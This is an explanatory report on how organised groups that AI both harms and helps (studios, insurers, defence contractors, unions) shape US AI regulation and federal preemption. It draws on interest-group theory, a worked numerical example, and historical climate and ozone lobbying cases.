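# Groups that AI both harms and helps, and how they shape its regulation

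## Which groups does AI both harm and help, and why do they matter to lawmakers?

Since 2024, American lawmakers' debate over how to regulate artificial intelligence has drawn in many organisations besides AI companies and their critics, including film studios, insurers, defence contractors and trade unions. Each of these loses something from AI and gains something else. They are split-interest groups, meaning organised groups that a technology, or a rule on it, harms in one way and helps in another.

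Read literally, that definition covers almost every large employer in the country, since most use some AI and worry about some of it. It is useful only for groups whose losses and gains are both large enough to make them lobby lawmakers, sometimes with conflicting requests. Studios, insurers, defence contractors and unions meet that test, though AI harms and helps them in different ways.

### Four ways of being split

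AI can both harm and help a film studio. If a developer copies the studio's films to train a video generator, the studio loses the licence fees it might have charged, and it may later lose viewers to what people make with the generator. But the studio can also use such tools to do its visual effects and dubbing for less. Its board can weigh the losses against the savings, so money may settle the studio's complaint, for example through a licence deal with the developer.

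In a union federation, AI can help some members and harm others. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, includes the electricians' union, whose members wire data centres, and the screen actors' union, whose members may lose work to digital replicas (computer-made likenesses of a real person's voice or appearance). An electrician's overtime does not make up for an actor's lost work, so the federation's officers have to find a position that both unions can accept.

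Insurers may use AI, insure against the harm it causes, or both. A health insurer that uses software to screen claims loses money from a rule that a doctor must review every refusal. A liability insurer sells cover to companies whose AI may injure somebody, so it gains from rules that make injuries rarer or their cost easier to predict. Some insurance groups do both kinds of business, and they can oppose one clause of a bill as users of AI and support another as insurers of its risks without contradicting themselves.

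Defence contractors can also be split, because they both sell AI and buy it. A firm might build a planning system for the army on a language model licensed from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). As a seller, the firm wants few limits on military use. But it also depends on a supplier that may forbid certain uses or fall out with the government, so a rule protecting its access to the model could help it more than light regulation would.

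The last kind of split is between benefits now and harms later, and it can arise even in a union whose members all do the same job. Building a data centre gives electricians and pipefitters work, but it needs few of them once it is running. The AI inside it may eventually displace workers elsewhere, perhaps including building workers. The construction work is fairly certain, whereas nobody knows how large the later losses would be. Union officers answer to current members, who need income now, so they have reason to give the early gain more weight.

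AI can both harm and help a single group in more than one of these ways. It harms some of the AFL-CIO's members and helps others, and it harms and helps the building trades at different times.

### Who makes the rules

Congress has passed no general law on AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Congress had stalled by June 2026 while the states pressed ahead with rules on children's chatbots, employers' use of AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, counted fewer than 200 AI bills across the states in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*).

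Most of those bills fail. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which disputes the White House's picture of runaway state regulation, cites a MultiState count from late 2025 of 136 laws out of 1,136 bills, or about one in eight. Even so, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) found that more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws in the 2026 term by 1 July. ABC News reported that governors vetoed or derailed several of the earlier, broader bills and that legislators returned with narrower ones. By August 2026, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed safety laws for AI developers in both Illinois and New York as enacted.

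A president can act faster than a legislature, but an executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. President Trump worked around that limit in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny certain federal broadband money to the states that had them. He also told his advisers to draft a statute that would override conflicting state laws.

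That last instruction had exceptions. The draft was to leave in place otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Each exception is a carve-out, a clause that exempts a named group, activity or kind of law from a rule.

The order has had less effect than its wording might suggest. Of the agencies with a deadline of 11 March 2026, only the Justice Department met it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026); it formed the task force on 9 January. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), Ropes & Gray expected the administration's likely legal theories to meet significant obstacles in court. Trump's next major order on AI, of 2 June 2026, instead asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release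 (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The framework is voluntary (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Agencies can also issue guidance explaining how they interpret the laws they already enforce. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to override state law. Colorado had by then replaced its act with a milder one, before any court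 ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it.

### What federal preemption means

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides it into two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. It is implied when courts infer this from a statute's structure and purpose, either because federal regulation fills the whole field, as in nuclear safety, or because state and federal law conflict. They conflict when nobody can comply with both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

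Congress can exempt some state laws from federal preemption with a savings clause, but groups that bargain over one can't be certain it will protect those laws. Courts have to interpret the clause, and they can find implied preemption beyond the statute's express words. In a car-safety case in 2000, the Supreme Court held that a federal scheme displaced injury claims under state law even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them.

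It also matters whether the federal rule is a ceiling, which state requirements may not exceed, or a floor, which they may exceed but not fall below. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been moving from a ceiling towards a floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that its text would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Savings clauses would keep, among other things, state rules for those who deploy and use AI. In November 2026 Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand.

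Under the original text, a state could still regulate how a health insurer uses its claims software, because the insurer is a deployer, but it could not place new audit duties on the software's developer. An insurer with both roles would still face the usage rules it dislikes, and would lose the protection of new audits, which it might want.

Fixed-term bans on state AI laws are the bluntest kind of preemption. The ten-year ban that Congress considered in 2025 would have displaced state rules without putting much in their place. The press usually calls such a ban a moratorium, which is easy to confuse with a construction moratorium, a temporary ban on building data centres.

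### Passing a bill, and stopping one

In every state except Nebraska, which has a single chamber, a bill needs a majority in both chambers and then the governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Passing a bill is harder in Congress, where somebody can stop it at each of the steps described in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

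After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether the committee will take it up. Most bills get no further. If the committee approves the bill, party leaders in the House decide whether it reaches the floor. There it can pass under a fast procedure that allows no amendments and needs two-thirds of those voting, or under terms set by the Rules Committee, where a simple majority is enough. In the Senate, ending debate to force a final vote usually takes three-fifths of the chamber, normally 60 senators. Both chambers must then agree to identical text. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto, which is rare. If the bill doesn't become law within one two-year Congress, its sponsors have to start again.

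Sponsors look for ways round these obstacles. Senate amendments usually don't have to relate to the bill they amend, so sponsors can attach a provision that would fail alone to a popular bill. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, and House Republicans used one, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, to carry the ten-year ban on state AI laws (Section 43201(c)). The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on what such a bill may contain, allowed the ban, but the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1, as The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* recounts. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, interprets the vote of 1 July 2025 as a clear rejection but thinks the pressure to centralise persists.

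Lawmakers can also combine several issues in one bill. In March 2026, Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) pointed to a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that might cover child safety, digital replicas, censorship and general AI rules in a single federal bill. Such a package gives groups with little interest in AI safety, such as actors or record labels, a reason to work to pass the whole bill.

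Split-interest groups matter to lawmakers because they can give either side of the debate over AI rules a different kind of reach. The AI industry has money. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more in the first quarter of 2026 than in any quarter before. Much of that money is opposed by the safety coalition, the groups that jointly press for binding rules on AI developers for various reasons. Unions have members in every state. Insurers have dealt with state regulators and legislatures for generations. Defence contractors have plants in many congressional districts, and studios are a large employer in California, where several of the biggest AI developers are based.

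A draft federal bill of June 2026 drew opposition from several of these directions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan had proposed preempting state laws for three years. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, but we can't tell from that sequence whether the unions influenced them or merely agreed with them.

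Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), while Trump keeps the veto. Unless one side gives way, a federal AI law will need Democratic votes and Trump's signature, so groups with allies in both parties should matter more to lawmakers.

### Dilute, broker, block or defect

There are four main possibilities for what split-interest groups do with this influence, and the evidence on each group has to be sorted among them.

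- **Dilution** is a change that weakens a bill which would have passed without the group that asked for the change.
- **Brokerage** is a change or alliance without which the bill would not have passed.
- **Blocking** is the use of influence to stop a bill altogether.
- **Defection** is leaving a coalition after securing one's own protection by law, contract or licence.

Dilution and brokerage can produce the same statute. Suppose insurers ask for an exemption from a state AI bill, the sponsor agrees, and the bill passes. If the sponsor already had the votes, the insurers diluted the bill. If a committee chair friendly to insurers would otherwise have let it die, the bill needed the exemption to pass. Telling the two cases apart requires estimating what would have happened without the exemption.

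Defections can be hard to notice because a group can leave a coalition without saying so. For example, a studio that signs a licence with an AI developer may stop lobbying while its name stays on last year's letter of support.

The main bills and orders in which these four kinds of conduct might appear run as follows:

- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier developers.
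- **July 2025:** The Senate strikes the ten-year ban on state AI laws.
- **September to December 2025:** California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) enact safety laws for frontier developers.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- **July 2026:** Illinois enacts SB 315, with independent audits of frontier developers.
- **November 2026:** Trahan proposes a FRONTIER Act that spares stronger state laws.

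## What does theory predict a group with split interests will do?

A group with split interests has to organise well enough to lobby and work out whether a given rule would do it more good than harm. Economists and political scientists have written about both problems since the 1960s, but mostly for groups whose interests all align. Their theories need some adapting to fit a film studio or a federation of unions.

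### Why some interests have lobbyists and others don't

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups usually won't act together to get something, even when every member would gain from it. Suppose a law would save each of a million consumers $10 a year. One consumer's letter to Congress makes almost no difference, and if the law passes she saves the $10 whether or not she wrote. So she has no reason to write, and neither does anyone else, even though they would all be better off if everyone did.

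Olson, an economist, described two main ways around this problem. In a small group, one member may gain enough from lobbying to pay for some of it alone. A large group must either compel its members to contribute or offer a selective incentive, a benefit that goes only to those who contribute. For example, doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of providing these benefits.

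Small groups are common in business. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He thought the small size of such groups was why single industries so often won tariffs or tax loopholes at the expense of millions of consumers. But he didn't think business as a whole was unusually powerful. Firms in general are as hard to organise as anyone else, and on questions that divide the country they face unions and other large organised groups.

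If Olson was right, the groups in the AI debate start from very unequal positions. A handful of film studios can easily pay for lobbyists. Unions collect dues to bargain over pay and can spend some of the money on politics. But the people a badly made AI system might injure in ten years don't know who they are. They belong with the consumers and taxpayers whom Olson called forgotten groups, and they depend on somebody else to lobby for them.

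His argument also suggests that a split-interest group has reason to put most of its lobbying effort into exemptions and payments for itself, and to leave general safety to others. A rule that makes AI safer for everyone benefits the group whether or not it helped to pass the rule, but nobody else will ask for an exemption for the group's members or payment for its films.

### AI companies as a new interest group

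In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) applies Olson's ideas to the AI companies themselves. He argues that policymakers don't yet know what harm AI will do, and can learn most of it only by letting companies deploy the technology. But an industry gains political power as it grows, so by the time policymakers know which rules they need, the companies may be strong enough to block those rules. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

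In his account, a group's power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether its votes are in places where they count. AI companies have the money, and split-interest groups can supply the rest, either to the companies or to their critics. Building unions bring jobs in particular districts, and actors bring public sympathy. An industry can also have allies in both parties, through its employers on the right and its unions on the left. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger calls this "double representation" in his work on climate policy.

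Callander would like lawmakers to keep these sources of power apart. They might regulate so that the firms with the most money are not also the ones with the most jobs, or hand AI regulation to an independent agency before the industry is strong enough to object. He adds that if the companies split politically, they may tell lawmakers more about the technology as they lobby against one another. His chapter is a short argument without data, and he says little about the customers, rivals and workers who have a stake on both sides. But delay matters for these groups too, because each year that lawmakers wait, more of them will have bought AI tools or signed contracts with developers, and they may have less reason to help regulate those developers.

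### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations and found that industry representatives did not always oppose expensive rules. Some were afraid he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the legal sellers were shut.

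Sixteen years later, Yandle (1999) argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation needs both parties, since neither a moral message nor campaign money is enough alone. He also stressed that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want bars shut on Sundays but would hardly support a ban on Sunday drinking. His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install costly scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the rule, as did interests tied to the dirtier coal of the eastern states, which benefited because it took away much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

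A film studio that wants AI developers to pay for training data resembles the bootleggers who benefited from Sunday closing laws. It cares a great deal about a clause on copying and little about one on catastrophic risk, and it gains from allying with people who have a moral case. But unlike the bootleggers, who lost nothing from Sunday closing, the studio uses the technology it wants lawmakers to regulate, so it bears part of the cost of any broad rule.

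What a group gives up in exchange for regulatory protection can grow over time. In Yandle's account of AT&T, the old American telephone monopoly, regulation protected the company's telephone business but kept it out of newer fields. As microwave, computer and satellite technology developed, those fields came to offer more growth than the protected business, and the demand for protection weakened. A studio that comes to rely on AI for its visual effects could similarly change its mind about regulation.

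The Baptists' side of the bargain also changes. The article *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) concludes that the pattern is universal but that the moral arguments that win vary greatly from one administration to the next. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws spared those on child safety, which suggests that his administration still accepted the argument for protecting children. Groups that want AI rules for commercial reasons would benefit from allies who can make that argument.

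### Sincere support and strategic accommodation

In June 1998 Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, a business group that opposed the Kyoto climate treaty. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, said that Shell had bowed to public pressure. Shell's chairman talked about developing the gas industry in countries with large coal reserves, and Yandle noted that the treaty would probably help natural gas at the expense of coal. Shell may have changed its mind about the climate, given in to its critics or seen a market for its gas, and Yandle's account doesn't rule out any of these.

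Sincere support for a rule is easy to confuse with strategic accommodation. A company's support is sincere if it would rather have the rule than no rule, whether for moral or commercial reasons. Under strategic accommodation, the company would rather have no rule, but it expects one anyway and backs a mild version to avoid a harsher one. By this definition Yandle's bootleggers are sincere, because they want the law, even if only out of greed. Political scientists have similarly argued over whether the employers who supported the Social Security Act of 1935 did so sincerely or strategically.

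The doubt extends to AI companies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 about regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads to policy that serves it at the public's expense. Asked what companies wanted, interviewees mentioned profit, a low regulatory burden and certainty about the rules, and one said "to look good". Most were more worried that big companies would get weak rules or exemptions than that they would seek heavy rules to keep out competitors. One described industry attempts to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. Insurers and studios deploy these models, so such a move would set them against the developers.

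These are the impressions of a small group, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI when interviewed, and most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Nobody can tell a company's motives from its press release, either. It is easier to watch what the company does when the threat of a harsher rule goes away. A sincere supporter should keep defending the rule, whereas a company that was only accommodating should start trying to weaken it or ask Congress to override it. The difference hardly matters to a sponsor who needs one more vote this week, but it matters a good deal after the bill becomes law.

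### Groups in the middle

Some groups have influence because of their position among other groups. In *Brokering Health Policy* (2005), the political scientist Michael Heaney examined how groups use informal contacts, formal coalitions and political parties to broker policy changes. His case was the 2003 overhaul of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people.

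Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz later studied 115 groups involved in the same law and interviewed representatives of 102 of them. *How Interest Groups Really Gain Influence* (Masket 2013) reports their finding that groups gained influence when their coalitions placed them between other groups in the network. A group can't simply choose such a position, because it depends on which coalitions other groups join. Heaney and Lorenz thought their analysis applied best to complex legislation, which would include most of the broader AI bills.

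A group with split interests should find it easier than most to become a go-between, since it has reasons to talk to both sides. A go-between is well placed to weaken a bill as well as to save one. Heaney's brokers are influential go-betweens, but they aren't necessarily brokers in the narrower sense of having supplied something a bill needed to pass.

Interest groups commonly talk to their opponents. *The Logic of Brokerage* (Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of roughly 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries and found that more than 40% spent time building networks with organisations whose interests conflicted with their own. This was more common among groups that sought an insider's place in policymaking across many issues, and less common among citizen groups. The survey measured contacts, so it can't show whether any law passed because of them.

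### A worked example

Suppose AI will cause a group to lose H = $100 million a year and gain B = $80 million a year. A proposed rule would prevent a share s of the loss but also remove a share c of the gain, perhaps by making the tools the group uses more expensive or slower to arrive. The rule is then worth sH − cB to the group, which will support it only if sH is larger than cB.

Suppose a broad rule, a general safety law, prevents 60% of the loss but removes half of the gain. A narrow rule deals only with the group's own complaint, say by requiring developers to pay for the films they copy. It prevents 50% of the loss and leaves the gain intact. The group may also sign licences with developers, which cut its loss from 100 to 30 before any law passes.

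| Rule and situation | Loss prevented (sH) | Gain given up (cB) | Worth to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule, no licences | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Narrow rule, no licences | 50 | 0 | +50 |
| Broad rule, after licences | 18 | 40 | −22 |
| Narrow rule, after licences | 15 | 0 | +15 |

Without licences, the group supports the broad rule but strongly prefers the narrow one. After the licences, it opposes the broad rule, even if nobody in the group has changed their opinion of AI. With the other numbers unchanged, the group turns against the broad rule once its loss falls below about 67. It would also do so if its loss stayed at 100 and its gain rose above 120, which is roughly what happened to AT&T's preference for protection.

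A group that loses from AI overall can still oppose a law restricting it. Before the licences, AI leaves the group 20 worse off on balance, but if the broad rule took 80% of the group's gain from AI instead of half, the group would oppose the rule (60 − 64 = −4).

The group's choice also depends on each rule's chance of passing. Suppose it has money for only one campaign, and the narrow rule is worth 50 to it and the broad rule 20. The narrow rule is then the better bet only if its chance of passing is more than 40% of the broad rule's. So a safety coalition can keep the group's support by convincing it that the narrow rule will never pass alone. This is why packages such as Senator Blackburn's draft are attractive.

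The order of events matters for the same reason. Suppose the narrow rule passes first and prevents 50 of the group's loss. If the broad rule would bring the total prevented to 60, it adds only 10 and still costs the group 40, so the group now opposes it. Even if the broad rule prevented 60% of the remaining loss, it would add only 30. A group can therefore defect without bad faith, simply because a law or contract arrived early. The coalition could win the group back with a side payment, a benefit unrelated to the bill's main purpose. After the licences, the payment would have to be worth more than 22.

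The same calculation applies to strategic accommodation. Suppose lawmakers offer the group, once it has its licences, a weak rule that prevents 10% of its loss and costs 10% of its gain. That rule is worth 3 − 8, or −5, so the group should oppose it if the alternative is no rule. But if the broad rule, worth −22, has more than about a 23% chance of passing otherwise, the group does better by supporting the weak one. Its public statements would then sound the same as a sincere supporter's.

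### Counting the votes

The calculations so far cover what the group wants, but for the safety groups the question is how the bill would change if it included what the group demands for its support.

Suppose the original bill is worth 100 to safety groups, and the group with split interests wants an amendment that lowers its value to 70. If the bill already had the votes, the amendment is dilution, and the safety groups lose 30. If the bill would have failed without the amendment, the amendment is brokerage, and they gain 70.

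Sponsors seldom know for certain whether the original bill would pass when they have to decide. Suppose the original is worth 100 to the safety groups and the amended bill is worth 70. If the original has a 50% chance and the amended bill is sure to pass, the groups can expect 50 from refusing the amendment and 70 from accepting it. They should accept whenever the original's chance is below 70%. If the amended bill might fail too, they should accept only if its chance is at least 1.43 times the original's (100 divided by 70).

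A failed bill can still lead to a later law, as when California enacted SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. If refusing the amendment meant defeat now but an 80% chance of passing the full bill the following year, waiting would be worth 80, minus any harm the delay allowed. A weak law might also use up legislators' interest in the subject, or make a stronger one easier to pass by setting up an agency to enforce it. These effects can be larger than the 30 at stake in the amendment itself, and they're harder to estimate.

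A group's own power can make the same deal both brokerage and dilution. Suppose the bill would have passed easily if insurers had stayed out of it, but they persuaded a committee chair to hold it until they got their exemption. The deal was brokerage because the bill would have died without the exemption, and dilution because it would have passed intact without the insurers. The sponsor, who had to deal with the insurers as they were, gained 70 by giving way, but someone asking whether insurers were good for AI safety should count a loss of 30.

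Evidence about this is usually indirect, such as a vote count from before the amendment or a similar bill that passed in another state without the exemption. Participants' accounts need some care, because a sponsor has reason to say that every concession was necessary, and a lobbyist has reason to tell her group's members that the bill would have been much worse without her.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

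Nobody knows H. The group may have a good idea of this year's lost licence fees, but the later harm from AI could be small or very large. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI costs the group 20 and a 20% chance that it costs 420. The average loss is 100, so the broad rule is still worth +20. But an officer who plans for the most likely case will put the loss at 20, value the rule at −28 and lobby against it. Callander, citing his own work with Li, adds that AI firms may know more about the harms than policymakers do and have little reason to tell them. The groups that would lose most in the unlikely case may therefore be the last to learn of the risk.

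The model also treats the group as a single person. But a federation may contain one union that would gain 80 from a rule and another that would lose 60. The net gain is 20, but neither union receives that amount. The federation's position depends on how it makes decisions. *Interest group governance and policy agendas* (2021), which compares cases of doctors' lobbying on mental health, argues that confederal groups can amplify minority voices, while majoritarian ones can silence them. If the losing union has more members and the majority rules, the federation will oppose a rule that benefits its members on balance. If each union can block a common position, the federation may take no position.

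Concern for its reputation can discourage a group from working with the other side or from leaving a coalition. Members may resent an organisation that works with the other side, so Hanegraaff and colleagues expected groups with strong ties to their members to avoid it. They found no direct evidence of this, although the lower figure for citizen groups fits the idea. A group that abandons its allies as soon as it has its own licence may also find it harder to recruit allies next time. In the example, the group that turned against the broad rule did so to save 22, so it would stay in the coalition if leaving meant losing more than 22 in goodwill.

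What a group asks for depends partly on whether it will bargain with the same people again. Hanegraaff and colleagues describe lobbying as a repeated game, in which a group may give up something on one issue to keep its access to policymakers on later ones. An insurer that deals with the same state legislators on car, health and property insurance might accept an AI rule it dislikes, or ask for less than it could get, even though this would be a mistake if only that bill mattered.

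### Whether coalitions change what groups want

All of this takes the group's wants as given and changes only how its gains and losses are calculated. A more basic objection is that groups can learn what they want by working with others. A union officer may come to estimate future harm as much greater after a year of meetings with AI safety researchers. Lobbyists who have to agree on a common letter may begin to defend all of it, including parts their members never asked for. Membership does seem to matter, since Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that a coalition's make-up is a key factor in how its member groups work together.

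Hanegraaff and colleagues come close to this view. They think some groups internalise policymakers' need for consensus and begin to act as go-betweens. Their survey can't show whether contact with opponents makes groups more willing to compromise, though, because groups that already like compromise would also seek out their opponents. Broad coalitions don't prove that anyone's preferences have changed either. Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that interest groups divide into something like two party camps at elections but not in debates over legislation. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009), which discusses their work, notes that groups may support the same policy for quite different reasons.

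A group's behaviour is most informative after it has got what it wanted. In the worked example, theory predicts that a group will drop the broad rule once licences have cut its loss to 30. If it keeps paying lobbyists to support that rule, something has changed its calculation. It may have changed its mind, or it may be protecting its reputation or hoping for future favours.

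## Did groups like these weaken or rescue earlier regulation?

Long before AI, lawmakers bargained with split-interest groups over pollution, car safety and copyright. Four of these fights ended long enough ago for historians and participants to argue about what the groups contributed.

### Climate: concessions that won one chamber

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which went public in January 2007, joined more than two dozen large companies with environmental organisations such as the Environmental Defense Fund. The companies included electric utilities, oil producers and carmakers. Any limit on carbon would raise the companies' costs, but by helping to write it they might get terms that suited them. They backed cap and trade, in which Congress sets a falling ceiling on total emissions and issues permits up to that ceiling, which companies can buy and sell.

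USCAP published its blueprint in January 2009. Two House Democrats, Henry Waxman and Ed Markey, released a draft bill in March, and their committee's *Discussion Draft Summary* (2009) described the global warming provisions as "modeled closely" on USCAP's recommendations. The draft would have cut emissions to 20% below their 2005 level by 2020. It did not specify who would get the emission permits, which were worth over $1 trillion between 2012 and 2025.

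Grist (2009), an environmental news site, reported that Waxman and Markey then had to bargain with moderate Democrats from the South and Midwest. The emissions cut for 2020 shrank to 17%, though some moderates had wanted 6%. The sponsors also lowered the required share of renewable electricity. The draft would have barred new coal plants after January 2015 unless they were as clean as gas plants, a standard no coal plant then met. According to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Climate Bill Gives Coal a Competitive Future*, the sponsors relaxed the standard and its start date.

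President Obama had called for the government to auction every emissions permit (AGC, *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continue Negotiations on Climate Change*, 2009). Waxman and Markey instead chose to give away 85% of them at the start, according to Scientific American's *How Should the U.S. Apportion the Right to Pollute?* The electricity sector would get 35%, and Waxman and Markey (2009) wrote in *Proposed Allowance Allocation* that they would divide this share using a formula the utility industry had recommended.

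These concessions did different amounts of damage. Lowering the 2020 target allowed more carbon into the air, while giving permits away mostly changed who paid, because the ceiling fixes total emissions whoever holds the permits. The giveaway can be seen as helping either customers or polluters. Waxman and Markey required local electricity distributors to use their permits to protect customers from price rises, but the Breakthrough Institute's *Climate Bill Analysis, Part 1* (2009) counted the whole electricity share among the 57.3% of permits that would go free to polluting industries.

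The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009 (Slocum, *Protecting Working Families in Climate Change Legislation*). It would have failed if four supporters had voted against it. No version came close to the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and the Democratic leader there, Harry Reid, gave up trying to pass one in July 2010.

Coal also had union support, an example of the double representation that Mildenberger describes in *Carbon Captured*. Industrial unions fear job losses and business associations resist the cost, so carbon polluters keep their influence when the government changes. Climate policy also divides unions among themselves and firms among themselves, and *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021), a review of the book in Chicago Policy Review, argues that these divisions leave coalitions too weak to pass a law.

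The miners' union had its own conditions for accepting a climate law. In *Statement on behalf of the United Mine Workers of America*, Trisko (2009) told a Senate committee that climate legislation was the greatest threat to the union's members. He asked for a lower 2020 target, free permits, more money for capturing and storing carbon, and a federal override of state trading schemes. He pointed to the acid rain law of 1990, which he said eliminated more than 30,000 mining jobs within a decade as power plants switched fuels.

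Even so, the union neither endorsed the House bill nor rejected it outright. The Supreme Court had opened the way in 2007 for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases, and the union's president, Cecil Roberts, wrote in a West Virginia newspaper that "either Congress acts or EPA acts," an open statement of strategic accommodation.

Historians disagree about whether USCAP's bargain helped. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol finds that it was lopsided from the start. The companies could help write the bill while belonging to trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had staked everything on the deal, so they kept making concessions on free permits and on offsets, the credits companies could use in place of cutting their own emissions. They also assumed that business support would bring Republican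 votes, but it brought none in the Senate.

Skocpol compares the climate campaign with the campaign for health reform in the same Congress. A coalition of unions and community groups spent $47 million over two years organising for health reform across dozens of states. It wanted a public insurance plan, dropped that demand in the final weeks, and kept pressing House Democrats until the law passed in March 2010. The climate campaign spent more on advertising alone but had no such network when its bill stalled.

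Eric Pooley, a journalist who wrote a history of the climate campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, replied in Grist. He agreed that environmentalists had failed to foresee the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of those years, but thought Skocpol gave too little weight to the recession and to Obama's decision to put health care first. Skocpol still thought USCAP had a bad strategy. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) cautions against drawing large lessons from either account, because most bills fail.

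By a strict definition, USCAP neither diluted nor brokered a law, because no law passed. It is hard to argue that a tougher bill would have passed, since earlier cap-and-trade bills had won 43, 38 and 48 votes in the Senate. The concessions probably saved the bill in the House, given the narrow margin. *Who Governs Climate Change?*, a study of the House vote, found that members whose districts had more carbon-intensive firms were less likely to support the bill, and these were the members Waxman was trying to win over. Skocpol's strongest point is about what the campaigners might have built with the same money and time, which vote counts can't test.

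### Ozone: a producer with something else to sell

DuPont was the world's dominant maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978, but DuPont resisted wider limits. A wider ban threatened one of its products, but if it also bound foreign competitors, it could create a market for replacements that DuPont was well placed to supply.

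In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Early in 1988 the company still said that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a statement quoted in Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont*. That March it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Yet in January 1990 it testified that a deadline of July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings of this kind.

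DuPont has credited science for its decision to stop making CFCs, particularly the report of an international panel on ozone trends. That report can explain the decision in March 1988, but the panel hadn't yet reported when DuPont changed its position in 1986. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) give more weight to DuPont's financial interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, DuPont had promising alternatives, and international rules offered it and a few other producers new markets. They also give some of the credit to the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and the threat of American regulation. Greenpeace goes further and argues that the industry had always planned to control the market for replacements.

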